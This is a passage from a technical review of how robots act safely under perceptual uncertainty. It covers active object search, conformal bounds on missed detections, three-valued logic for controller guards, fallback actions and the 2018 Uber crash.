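Lewis and colleagues tested the system in 232 simulated houses that were new to it. In each house they chose four object types that were present and four that were absent, and ran a search for each type from four starting points. This gave 7,424 episodes per method with a budget of 8 actions, and the same number with a budget of 12. The penalty was 5 for a wrong YES, 2 for a wrong NO and 0.5 for an abstention, plus a small amount for distance travelled. The risk is the average of these penalties.

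The baselines differ in how they choose the next view. One chooses at random, one goes to the nearest unvisited viewpoint, and one seeks the most new coverage. Another combines coverage with information about which rooms usually contain the object, and the last looks again around the strongest detection. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for YES and NO. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of those answers that are correct, with recall, the share of cases with that true answer that the robot identifies. Abstentions count as missed cases.

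| Method | Risk, 8 actions | Answer rate | Macro-F1 | Risk, 12 actions | Answer rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVantage | 0.384 | 58.1% | 0.604 | 0.365 | 63.9% | 0.656 |
| Random | 0.427 | 35.0% | 0.434 | 0.420 | 36.1% | 0.451 |
| Nearest viewpoint | 0.398 | 39.4% | 0.491 | 0.395 | 33.7% | 0.464 |
| Most new coverage | 0.422 | 30.5% | 0.406 | 0.385 | 47.1% | 0.534 |
| Likely rooms | 0.396 | 37.7% | 0.484 | 0.382 | 35.6% | 0.490 |
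| Strongest detection | 0.407 | 33.3% | 0.446 | 0.369 | 51.6% | 0.585 |

SafeVantage answers far more often than the baselines, at a slightly lower risk. With 12 actions, its risk is only 0.004 below that of the best baseline, and a robot that never moved and always abstained would score 0.5. On 233 further houses, SafeVantage again had lower risk and higher macro-F1 than the comparison methods, so its advantage is probably not specific to the first set.

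In one episode there was a paper towel in the room, but the "likely rooms" baseline travelled 13.7 metres without seeing it and answered NO, treating an unsuccessful search as evidence of absence. SafeVantage found four supporting views in 5.4 metres and answered YES.

SafeVantage can make this mistake too, because it requires two agreeing views only for YES. It decides NO from the learned probability alone, with no minimum share of the house that the robot must search. Lewis and colleagues state that coverage contributes to the probability but does not guarantee absence.

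The penalties are also poorly suited to crossing a road. They give NO a lower expected penalty than abstaining whenever the object has less than a 25% chance of being present. For a robot that moves when the answer is NO, a wrong NO should carry the largest penalty. If that penalty were 50 instead of 2, the robot should answer NO only when the chance that the object is present is below 1%.

A smaller test gives more direct evidence that coverage matters for absence. Lewis and colleagues built a rule that combines coverage with the detection evidence. Using scans of real rooms, they set its threshold on 6 scenes and tested it on 12 others. The rule recognised 98.3% of the cases in which the robot had observed the object's absence, and 93.5% of its negative answers were right. A rule that used only the score recognised 5.1% of those cases, and half of its negative answers were wrong. The difference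 is very large, although the test included only 12 scenes.

### Bounds on missed objects

Conformal risk control can put a limit on the miss rate itself. It extends conformal prediction from the coverage of a set to the average of a chosen loss, which here is the fraction of objects missed in an image. Taylor and colleagues apply it to a fixed detector as follows:

1. For each of n labelled images and each candidate threshold, find the fraction of labelled objects with no matching box that scores at least that high.
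2. Add up the fractions, add 1 as if the next image were a complete failure, and divide by n + 1.
3. Keep the highest threshold for which the result is at most α, the chosen miss budget.

For a new image from the same conditions, the expected fraction of missed objects is then at most α. The bound includes objects that the detector never found, whereas many other conformal methods for object detection cover only the objects it did find.

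Taylor and colleagues took this step from the method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025). Two of the losses that paper proposes for setting the confidence threshold only compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. If an image contains two pedestrians and the detector marks one of them and a postbox, the loss is zero. Taylor and colleagues avoid this by requiring each object to have its own matching box.

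They also found that the bound doesn't carry over from one kind of weather to another. With a miss budget of 20%, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, sand and snow kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On another dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated at night met the 20% budget, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With that many false alarms, a robot that may go only when it detects no car would hardly ever move. The budget also couldn't be much stricter, because 11% to 18% of objects have no matching box at any threshold.

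A detector can also meet a limit on the average fraction of cars missed and still miss a car in every image. If every image contains ten cars and the detector misses one each time, the loss is 10%, but every "no further cars" is wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a stricter bound for a proposition judged from the whole image. The method measures how far each image is from a reference in a learned numerical representation, and counts the proposition as true when the distance is below a threshold. It calibrates the threshold on complete runs so that, with probability at least 1 − α, it counts the proposition as true at every moment of a new run when the proposition is true. Every image has a distance, so the calculation still works when a box is missing. The bound doesn't limit false alarms, and it requires new runs to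 resemble the calibration runs.

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes choosing a threshold at which the detector misses no foreground pedestrians in the test images, and treats these pedestrians as the safety-critical ones. But even a detector that misses none of 300 independent pedestrians could have a true miss rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence.

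Labels on camera images usually include only what an annotator could see, so a car completely hidden behind a van doesn't count as missed in these image-based rates. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) instead uses the true positions of all objects in each calibration environment. It enlarges the detector's boxes until, from every sampled robot position, they enclose every object. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration environments, the enlarged boxes fail to enclose every object in at most a fraction ε of new environments. A planner that avoids the boxes can use this bound to limit its collision rate. The method can cover an object the detector missed only by enlarging a box around something else nearby, so it can't cover anything if the detector returns no boxes.

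## Evaluating a guard when some of its inputs are uncertain

The thresholds give each perceptual proposition one of three values, but most guards combine several propositions. If the light is green and the robot can't tell whether a car is coming, the designer needs a rule for evaluating "the light is green and no car is coming". Several rules are reasonable, and the choice among them can determine whether the robot crosses or waits.

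### Two sets of truth tables

Kleene's strong three-valued logic gives a definite answer whenever the known inputs determine the result. An "and" is false if either part is false, and an "or" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is uncertain. The database language SQL uses the same logic for missing values, as Benson, Komarath and colleagues note in *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty* (2025). In the main alternative, Bochvar's logic (also known as weak Kleene logic), one uncertain input makes the whole formula uncertain.

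In both systems, "not" swaps true and false and leaves uncertain unchanged. The tables for "and" and "or" are below. The order of p and q makes no difference.

| p | q | p and q (Kleene) | p and q (infectious) | p or q (Kleene) | p or q (infectious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | **true** | **uncertain** |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
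| uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain |
| uncertain | false | **false** | **uncertain** | uncertain | uncertain |
| false | false | false | false | false | false |

Kleene's tables are easy to program if the designer ranks false below uncertain and uncertain below true, as Bruns and Godefroid do in *Generalized Model Checking*. "And" then returns the lower of its two inputs, and "or" returns the higher.

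Suppose a robot may cross the road if the guard "the light is green or an officer is waving pedestrians across" is true. Sun glare on the lamp makes the first part uncertain, but the officer is clearly waving. Under Kleene's tables the guard is true and the robot crosses. Under the infectious tables the guard is uncertain, so the robot waits at the kerb until the glare goes away, even though the officer is waving it across.

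Kleene's answer looks better here, but that depends on why the light was uncertain. Aldini, Mezzina and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* that Kleene's third value stands for missing information, while Bochvar's stands for something meaningless. If the camera has a cracked lens, its report about the officer is also suspect, and Bochvar's infectious tables give the more sensible result. Kleene's tables make more sense if the only problem is glare on the lamp, since that gives no reason to doubt a clear view of the officer.

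If a guard joins its conditions only with "and", the two systems permit the action in the same cases, because every condition has to be true. When the action isn't permitted, they can differ on whether the guard is false or uncertain. If a car is definitely coming and the light is uncertain, "the light is green and no car is coming" is false under Kleene's tables and uncertain under the infectious ones. With the infectious tables, a robot that looks again whenever a guard is uncertain would waste time rechecking the light, although the car already rules out crossing.

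A programmer can also end up with a third system by accident. Many languages evaluate a condition from left to right and stop once the answer is known. If an uncertain input raises an error, the result depends on the order of the parts, so two programmers who order the same guard differently could get robots that behave differently. Aldini and colleagues describe this order-dependent evaluation as McCarthy's logic. In the example above, "an officer is waving or the light is green" is true, but "the light is green or an officer is waving" raises an error at the first part.

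### One extra proposition for the whole controller

In the University of Texas design, Yang and colleagues add a self-loop to every state, meaning a transition back to the same state. Its guard is a single extra proposition called "uncertain". On each image, the robot evaluates all the propositions in the controller, then chooses one transition whose guard is true. This design does not use either set of tables to evaluate guards.

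This is easy to add to an existing controller, but it doesn't settle whether an irrelevant uncertain input should stop the robot. The colour of the light doesn't matter while the robot is still walking towards the crossing, but if any one doubtful proposition makes "uncertain" true, glare on the lamp could stop the robot there. The problem gets worse as controllers use more propositions. If a controller has ten propositions and each is independently uncertain in 10% of images, at least one is uncertain in 65% of images. A guard that depends on only two of the ten has an uncertain input in 19% of images.

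Yang and colleagues also don't specify which transition takes priority when the self-loop and another transition are both possible. In their robot-arm task, if "yellow" scores 0.6 and "red" scores 0.3, the arm may either leave the block on the table or do nothing, and both choices are harmless.

An uncertain input is more dangerous when the guard contains a negation. Suppose "a car is coming" scores 0.3. That makes it uncertain, so it isn't on the controller's list of true propositions, and under the closed-world assumption the controller treats "no car is coming" as true. The guards of the self-loop and the crossing transition are now both true, and nothing in the design prevents the robot from choosing to cross. The published crossing example avoids this because its guard requires "the light is green" to be on the list.

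A designer can close the gap by adding "and not uncertain" to every other guard. The robot then always takes the self-loop when any proposition in the controller is uncertain, so it stops even when that proposition is irrelevant. Computing "uncertain" separately for each state, using only the propositions in the guards on its outgoing transitions, reduces these unnecessary stops. A more precise solution is to drop the extra proposition, evaluate each guard with Kleene's tables, and let the robot act only on a guard that is true. The robot can then act on the officer's signal despite the glare, and it does not cross when there might be a car.

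### When Kleene evaluation is too cautious

If a guard evaluates to true or false under Kleene's tables, it has that value whatever the uncertain propositions turn out to be. In this sense the tables are safe, provided that the definite inputs are right (Assumption 1). But they sometimes return "uncertain" even when the guard would have the same value however the uncertain propositions were resolved.

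Suppose a designer has one rule for buses and another for all other vehicles, and both let the robot cross if the vehicle has stopped. With p for "the vehicle is a bus" and q for "the vehicle has stopped", the combined guard is:

(p and q) or (not p and q)

The guard here is "(p and q) or (not p and q)", where p means the vehicle is a bus and q means it has stopped. If the robot detects that the vehicle has stopped but can't tell what kind it is, q is true and p is uncertain. "Not p" is then uncertain too, so both halves of the guard are uncertain, and so is the whole guard. The robot therefore waits to identify the vehicle, even though the guard is true whether or not it is a bus.

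Kleene's tables calculate the value of each part of a guard from the values of its smaller parts. Once both halves of "p or not p" are "uncertain", the calculation ignores that one must be true and the other false. This can make the result "uncertain" when the guard's value is already settled, but only if an uncertain proposition appears in the guard both as p and as "not p". In all other guards Kleene evaluation is exact, because it is logically possible for all the uncertain propositions to take the values least favourable to the guard at once. A guard that isn't true under Kleene's tables is false under those values, so "true" would have been the wrong answer. Likewise, a guard that isn't false under the tables is true under the most favourable values, so "false" would have been wrong.

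### Checking every completion

Bruns and Godefroid propose a stricter definition, which they call the thorough semantics. A completion replaces each uncertain value with true or false. A formula is true if it is true in every completion, false if it is false in every completion, and uncertain only if the completions disagree. The bus guard has two completions and is true in both, so its thorough value is true.

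The simplest way to evaluate a single guard is to try every completion, meaning every assignment of true or false to its uncertain propositions. Two uncertain propositions have four completions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Other methods are often much faster, but Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking* lists the general problem as NP-complete for formulas without time operators, so no known method is fast in every case. Kleene evaluation, by contrast, takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

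Specifications in linear temporal logic require more computation. Ordinary and Kleene-style model checking are both PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula, so they can already be slow in the worst case. Godefroid and Piterman (2008) showed in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited* that the search for a suitable completion is 2EXPTIME-complete, not EXPTIME-complete as researchers had believed. The time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the formula. It is polynomial in the size of the model, though the degree of the polynomial depends on the formula.

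Designers seldom need to try every completion. Kleene evaluation is already exact for Fränzle and Hein's overtaking guard, because all 635 of its cell statements state that something is absent. Trying every completion would be infeasible if all of those statements were uncertain. In *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018) report that the two methods agree on most practically useful formulas of linear temporal logic. They agree on the rule against crossing while the light is not green, for example, because each proposition in it appears either only negated or only unnegated.

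Where the definitions disagree, the designer can often rewrite the guard before the robot runs. For example, the bus guard simplifies to "the vehicle has stopped". *Semantic Minimization of 3-Valued Propositional Formulae* (Reps, Loginov and Sagiv, 2002) gives an algorithm that always finds a version of the formula that returns definite answers as often as possible.

Sometimes the rewritten guard is longer. Suppose a robot has to cross a one-way street:

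(traffic comes from the left and the left is clear) or (traffic does not come from the left and the right is clear)

If the robot can't tell the direction of traffic but both sides are clear, it may go whichever way the traffic runs, yet Kleene's tables evaluate the guard as "uncertain". Adding "or (the left is clear and the right is clear)" makes the guard true in this case. The extra condition doesn't change the result when every input is known to be true or false, so an engineer might delete it as redundant.

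This guard is a small multiplexer, a formula in which some inputs select which other input matters. Benson and colleagues show that multiplexers become much harder to evaluate when inputs can be unknown. With three selecting inputs and eight others, a program needs to look up only four inputs if all eleven are known. If some may be unknown, it may have to look up all eleven to find the thorough value. Those extra look-ups would slow down a robot that calls a detector for each proposition. For monotone formulas, in which changing an input from false to true can never make the result false, uncertainty increases the number of look-ups by at most a constant factor.

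Even the thorough value doesn't reflect facts that aren't in the formula. Suppose every block on a table is red or yellow. If the robot can't see a block's colour, "the block is red or the block is yellow" is uncertain under both definitions, because one completion makes both parts false. A designer who knows that completion is impossible has to exclude it explicitly.

### Two Boolean variables for three values

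Most model checkers and planners accept only true and false, but a designer can store the third value in two ordinary Boolean variables for each proposition:

| Value of "a car is coming" | Known true | Known false |
|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 0 |
| false | 0 | 1 |
| uncertain | 0 | 0 |

The detector never sets both variables to 1, since a score can't be above the true threshold and below the false one. To translate a guard, the designer proceeds as follows:

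1. Move every "not" inwards until it applies to a single proposition. For example, "not (p and q)" becomes "not p or not q".
2. Replace each plain p with "p is known true".
3. Replace each "not p" with "p is known false".

The guard "the light is green and no car is coming" becomes "green is known true and car is known false". The translated formula is true exactly when the original is true under Kleene's tables. To check whether the guard is false, the designer translates its negation, which gives "green is known false or car is known true". If neither translation is true, the guard is uncertain.

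*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses this encoding in a planner for a robot that handles cups, boxes and drawers. A vision-language model evaluates propositions such as "the cup is empty". An action that gathers information about a proposition is available only while both of the proposition's variables are 0. Because the result of an observation can't be predicted during planning, each such action is split into two versions, one that makes the proposition known true and one that makes it known false. The planner picks the version that suits its plan, and the robot replans if it observes something else. An ordinary planner can solve the resulting problem. The planning model assumes that observations are exactly correct, which is Assumption 1 again.

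Godefroid describes a similar method for model checking. It gives every proposition p a partner that stands for its negation and replaces each "not p" in the specification with that partner. The checker then runs twice. In the pessimistic run, which uses the same values as the table above, an uncertain proposition and its partner are both false. In the optimistic run, both are true. The specification is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic one, and uncertain otherwise.

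Menghi and colleagues built this method on the model checker NuSMV and tried it on a vacuum-cleaning robot. In their example, the designer hasn't decided whether the robot may draw in dust while it is still moving to the cleaning site. The requirement that it draw in dust only at the site passes the optimistic check and fails the pessimistic one. The calculation is the same for these unfinished design decisions as for doubtful images. *3vLTL* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2023) also treats p and "not p" as separate symbols. The tool it presents turns a temporal formula into an automaton that accepts the runs on which the formula has whichever of the three values the user chooses, and saves the automaton in a format that standard libraries can read.

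### Rounding against the action

If a robot acts only when a guard is true, and so does the same thing whether the guard is false or uncertain, the designer can replace each uncertain input with whichever ordinary truth value counts against the action. An uncertain p becomes false where the guard contains p, and true where it contains "not p". It follows from the encoding that the guard then permits the action in exactly the same cases as under Kleene's tables, so evaluating it does not require a third value.

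The guard gives the same result whether the designer merges "uncertain" with "false" at the start of the calculation or at the end. Merging at the start means counting both an uncertain p and an uncertain "not p" as not true. The results match because Kleene's tables follow the two-valued rules for truth: an "and" is true only if both parts are true, and an "or" is true only if at least one part is. Bruns and Godefroid prove the same equivalence for temporal formulas, which are true under the three-valued definition exactly when they pass the pessimistic run.

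The guard "the light is green and no car is coming" is a simple test. Its value under Kleene's tables, and the resulting behaviour, are:

| | Car: false | Car: uncertain | Car: true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green: true** | true, cross | uncertain, wait | false, wait |
| **Green: uncertain** | uncertain, wait | uncertain, wait | false, wait |
| **Green: false** | false, wait | false, wait | false, wait |

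The robot crosses in one case out of nine, when "green" scores above the true threshold of 0.45 and "car" scores below the false threshold of 0.2. A two-valued controller that used those two numbers as its cutoffs for the light and the car would cross in the same case. The false threshold for the light and the true threshold for the car don't affect what the robot does.

Abstaining still has an advantage over a single shared cutoff of 0.45, which would treat a possible car scoring 0.3 as absent. But that advantage comes from using a different cutoff for each proposition, which is also possible with two-valued logic.

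Rounding an uncertain input against the guarded action works only if that action is the riskier one. Suppose a robot is already in the road and its controller has the guard "stop if a car is coming". If the detection is uncertain, the robot keeps going. The designer should make stopping the default and put the guard on continuing, as in "keep going only if no car is coming". The robot then stops when the detection is uncertain, although the middle of a road may not be a good place to stop.

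### Where the third value changes the robot's behaviour

No single way of rounding an uncertain proposition to true or false is cautious for every guard if the proposition is negated in some guards but not in others. Suppose the robot crosses if the light is green and presses the request button if it isn't. With any single cutoff for "green", the robot always does one or the other. If it should do neither while it is unsure, the controller needs separate variables for "known green" and "known not green". Both are false when the robot is unsure, so together they represent the third value, "uncertain".

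Opposite signs are easy to overlook in ordinary code. In "if a car is coming, wait; otherwise, cross", the word "otherwise" implicitly means "no car is coming". If the program tests only whether "a car is coming" is true, it takes the second branch when the answer is uncertain, and the robot crosses. The designer should write out the full condition for each branch, so that the robot crosses only when "a car is coming" is known to be false.

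The same problem affects designs that estimate each proposition once and pass the estimate to every guard. *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a robot whose mission automaton takes only true and false as inputs. The robot lacks precise information about the objects around it, so it estimates these inputs at each step. An estimate that is safe for one action can be unsafe for another that depends on the opposite value.

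How a guard should round an uncertain proposition may also depend on the action. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot that repairs equipment on the Moon. The controller stores each proposition as true, false or undecided, and resets it to undecided if a measurement after an action is inconclusive. For actions that the robot can undo, the controller fills in undecided values with assumptions, such as those in an inventory record that may be wrong. For actions that the robot can't undo, such as pulling a module out of a powered unit and ruining the connector, the controller requires every precondition to be verified.

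In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, this controller never took an irreversible action on a false precondition. A rule that always acted on assumptions took such an action in 7% of the trials. A rule that verified everything before every action took a median of 1.50 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 for the mixed rule. These results support keeping "undecided" in memory as a third value until the robot knows which action it is considering, because a controller that had already rounded it to true or false couldn't apply both rules. The trials didn't test measurements that are wrong but reported with high confidence.

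As with the cost-based thresholds, the third value also matters if uncertainty has its own response, such as Zhao and colleagues' information-gathering actions.

### "Still running" is a different third value

Many robots use a behaviour tree, a tree of small tasks and tests, instead of a finite-state controller. Each task or test returns Success, Failure or, if an action hasn't finished yet, Running. A Sequence node works through its children from left to right and moves to the next only when the current one succeeds. A Selector node moves on only when the current one fails, so designers use it for fallbacks.

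In *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*, Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026) use Kleene's third value both for Running and for a measurement too close to a boundary to judge. This is mathematically convenient, but a robot often has to treat the two cases differently. It should carry on if "walk to the kerb" is still running, but carrying on may be wrong if "no car is coming" is uncertain. Runtime monitors also use a third value, for a requirement that the run so far has neither met nor broken, and Belardinelli and colleagues warn that this isn't the same as imperfect information about the system.

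Test nodes in a behaviour tree normally return only Success or Failure, so a single test can't also represent uncertainty. A designer can instead use two tests, one that succeeds if a car is known to be coming and one that succeeds if a car is known not to be coming, and put the response to uncertainty in a branch that runs when both fail. Returning Running from a single uncertain test can leave the robot stuck. Suppose a Selector's first child is a Sequence that tests "no car is coming" and then crosses, and its second child asks a person for help. If the test returns Running, the Sequence doesn't reach the crossing action, so the robot stays safely at the kerb. But the Selector tries its second child only after the first returns Failure, which may never happen, so the robot may never ask for help.

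## Choosing what the robot does while it is uncertain

A robot does something even when its guard is uncertain, if only stand still. In the design by Yang and colleagues, the self-loop makes standing still the fallback action in every state. This works for a robot waiting at the kerb, but it can be dangerous for one already in the road.

### Stopping halfway across

Suppose the robot takes six seconds to cross the road, and after three seconds the sun puts glare on the lamp. "The light is green" becomes uncertain, the self-loop applies, and the robot stops in the middle of the road. If the glare lasts a minute, the light may turn red while the robot is still standing there. If it had kept walking, it would have reached the far kerb in three more seconds.

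For a moving vehicle, "do nothing" is also ambiguous. A car that holds a speed of 50 km/h while its software waits for a clearer image travels about 14 metres every second.

A fallback therefore has to meet a general requirement: from every state in which uncertainty can arise, it must keep the robot safe for as long as the uncertainty lasts. A designer can test this with a model checker:

1. List the joint states in which a guard can be uncertain.
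2. Start the model in each of them, and allow the controller only its fallback action.
3. Let the environment do anything the model permits, and let the detector stay uncertain forever.
4. Check that no run reaches an unsafe state.

Standing still passes this test at the kerb but fails in the road, because in some runs a car arrives before the glare clears. Walking on to the far kerb passes if no car can reach the robot in the three seconds it still needs. A car at 50 km/h covers 42 metres in that time. The robot may be unable to check for cars with glare in its camera, so before it leaves the kerb it should check that no car can reach it during the full six-second crossing. Its fallback in the road can then be to finish crossing.

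If no fallback passes in a given state, the robot should enter that state only when it already has the information it needs to leave.

### What each fallback needs

| Fallback action | Condition for safety | How it can fail at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | Nothing can hit the robot where it stands | The robot is in a traffic lane |
| Look again | The robot is safe while it looks | A car arrives before a clear image does |
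| Move to get a better view | Every position on the way is safe, even if the doubtful proposition has its worst value | The robot edges into a lane it can't see |
| Take an action acceptable in every remaining case | The true case is among those considered, and such an action exists | The detector missed a car, so the robot never considered that case |
| Stop in a safe state | The robot can get there in time and stay there | Traffic blocks the way back to the kerb |
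| Ask a person | The robot is safe until the answer arrives, and the answer is right | The connection fails, or the person misreads the image |

Looking again and asking a person are only ways for the robot to get more information, so the designer also has to choose a physical action for it to take in the meantime, such as holding still.

Moving for a better view can be safe even next to traffic. If a van is parked at the kerb, the robot can walk to the van's outer edge and see along the lane without standing in it. The designer still has to consider cyclists who pass close to the van.

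Even stopping can be unsafe in a crowd, because people may walk into a stationary robot. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same safety check to the fallback as to the main plan. The system predicts where each tracked pedestrian will be over the next few steps. A path passes if the robot's predicted distance from every pedestrian is at least the required clearance plus a margin for prediction error, which the system keeps updating from recent errors. If the main plan fails, the system tests holding still, slowing down, and braking in a straight line or a turn. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

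These records enter the guarantee. Over a long run, the share of steps at which the robot is too close to someone is at most the sum of:

- the chosen error rate
- the share of steps with a pedestrian the system failed to track
- the share of steps with no certified action
- a term that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

If the chosen error rate is 5% and the robot has no certified action in 3% of steps, the bound is at least 8%. This guarantee is weaker than one that assumes braking is always safe, but it is more useful to a designer, who can see how often the robot had no certified action.

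### Finding an action that suits every remaining case

Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automate the search for an action that is acceptable in every remaining case. They use Event-B, a modelling language that describes a system as a set of events, each with a guard and an action. The designer also states invariants, which are conditions that every event must preserve, and begins with a controller that always knows the true state. The tool then transforms it as follows:

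1. It gives every quantity a true value and a perceived value. The controller's guards use the perceived value, while its actions and the safety requirement apply to the true one.
2. For each perceived state, it works out which true states are possible and which of the controller's events would be right in each.
3. For each combination of events that might be right, it creates a new event that permits only what all of them permit.

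In their example, a heater and cooler must keep a pool between 30 and 40 degrees, using a sensor that can be wrong by up to 3 degrees. If the sensor reads 29, the original controller may raise the temperature by 11 degrees. But the pool could be at 32, in which case it would end up at 43.

A reading of 29 means the pool's true temperature is between 26 and 32. If it is below 30, the controller should heat the pool, and a rise of 4 to 10 degrees works for every temperature from 26 up to 30. If it is 30 or more, the controller should keep the pool in range, and a rise of 0 to 8 degrees works. A rise of 4 to 8 degrees works in both cases, because a rise of 4 brings a pool at 26 up to 30 and a rise of 8 brings a pool at 32 up to 40. The controller can therefore choose a rise of 4 to 8 degrees without knowing which case it is in.

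More generally, for a reading r and a maximum error e, the safe changes are:

30 − r + e ≤ change ≤ 40 − r − e

This range is 10 − 2e degrees wide. It is 4 degrees wide for an error of 3, shrinks to a single value for an error of 5, and is empty for any larger error.

Sometimes the events have no action in common even though a safe action exists. In a variant of the example, an energy-saving rule limits changes to 4 degrees when the pool is already in range. If the sensor reads 27, the true temperature is between 24 and 30. A pool at 24 needs to warm by at least 6 degrees, but the energy-saving rule lets a pool at 30 warm by at most 4. Kobayashi and colleagues then use another transformation, which keeps the safety requirement but lets the controller use an event outside its usual conditions. The controller heats by 6 to 10 degrees, which is safe throughout the range but may break the energy-saving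 rule.

In this variant, the original transformation works for sensor errors of up to 2 degrees, and the more permissive one works for errors of up to 5 degrees. For larger errors, the designer needs a better sensor or a looser requirement. Kobayashi and colleagues derive these limits from the transformed models, so a designer can use them to decide how accurate a sensor to buy.

A set of n events can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, but the tool removes those that can't occur. For example, if errors are at most 3 degrees, no reading leaves heating, cooling and staying in range all possible. If errors can reach 7 degrees, a reading of 35 leaves all three possible, and no single change is then safe.

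The same reasoning applies when the robot cannot tell whether the light is red or green, and the fallback depends on where the robot is. At the kerb, waiting is acceptable whichever colour the light is, but crossing is acceptable only if it is green, so the robot waits. Halfway across, standing still is acceptable only while the light stays green. Walking on is acceptable with either colour if the robot checked the traffic before it set out, so in that case it keeps walking.

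The method assumes a limit on the sensor's error. If the designer assumed an error of at most 3 degrees and the reading is off by 4, the cases considered may not include the true one, and the proof no longer applies. This limit is a version of Assumption 1, and it is harder to justify for a camera that can mistake a pedestrian for a waste bin. A National Institute of Informatics news release about the method, *Transformation of controller software for ensuring safe behavior under perceptual uncertainty*, lists misclassified objects as future work.

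### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how its software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
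| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
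| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Starts to slow gradually and sounds an alert |

The car detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but its software kept changing how it classified her. Because of this uncertainty, it repeatedly discarded its record of her earlier positions, which was good evidence of where she was going. It also treated objects labelled "other" as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

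Slowing down would have been acceptable under all of these labels, although unnecessary for a vehicle that stayed in the next lane. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back braking for a second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After that, the software could brake at its maximum only if this would avoid the collision, which was no longer possible. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but until about a second before the impact she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber later changed the software to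 keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake at the permitted maximum even when this can only make a collision less severe.

The Uber crash shows that labelling an object as unknown doesn't protect anyone if the software then assumes the object is standing still. It doesn't show how a controller with an explicit "uncertain" value would have performed, because Uber's software had no such value. A single crash also can't show how often braking earlier would have been a false alarm. The NTSB also criticised Uber's poor supervision of its operators, so the software was only part of the failure.

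### Planning what to observe

Looking again helps a robot only if the next observation can differ from the last. For example, a robot may be able to tell whether a sealed box is empty by weighing it, but not by taking more images of it. BKLVA, a planner by Zhao and colleagues, stores each proposition as two Boolean variables. When the goal depends on an unknown proposition, BKLVA can include an observation such as weighing the box in its plan.

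Zhao and colleagues tested it in simulated tasks built from real photographs. After each action, the simulation returned photographs of the resulting scene. In Cup Pick-Place, all the relevant facts are visible from the start. In Drawer Cleaning, the robot has to open a drawer to find out what is inside, then move the contents to a box. In Sort Weight, it has to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which takes at least 14 steps. Each method had 10 runs with different random seeds:

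| Method | Cup Pick-Place | Drawer Cleaning | Sort Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Plan directly from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Describe the images in text, then plan | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Label propositions, then plan | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only ten runs, a result of 80% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, although the gap between 80% and 10% is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the third value. BKLVA uses a conventional planner that searches for a valid sequence of actions, while all the baselines except the random one get their plans from a language model, so part of BKLVA's advantage may come from better planning on long tasks.

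BKLVA often took detours. Its score for success weighted by path length was 0.32 in Drawer Cleaning, which implies that in successful runs the shortest possible route averaged only 40% of the length of the route it took. A run counted as a failure if the system reached the step limit, got stuck, or did something forbidden, such as picking up a full cup. Zhao and colleagues combine these outcomes, so the results don't show how many of the failures were harmless. They also demonstrated the system on a real four-legged robot, which looked into cups from above to find the empty ones, but they give no success rate for it.

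Besides Assumption 1, the planner assumes that once the robot knows a proposition's value, the proposition never becomes unknown again. The value can change only through a new observation or the robot's own actions. This is reasonable for the contents of a drawer that nobody else opens, but not for a traffic light. If the robot saw a green light and then turned to look for cars, it would treat the light as green until it looked at the light again, however long that took. A designer using this planner near traffic should give each observation an expiry time, after which the proposition becomes unknown again.

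If an observation resolves none of the robot's uncertainty, the robot replans from the same information and may well choose the same observation again. It could repeat this until it reaches the step limit.

### Uncertainty that never ends

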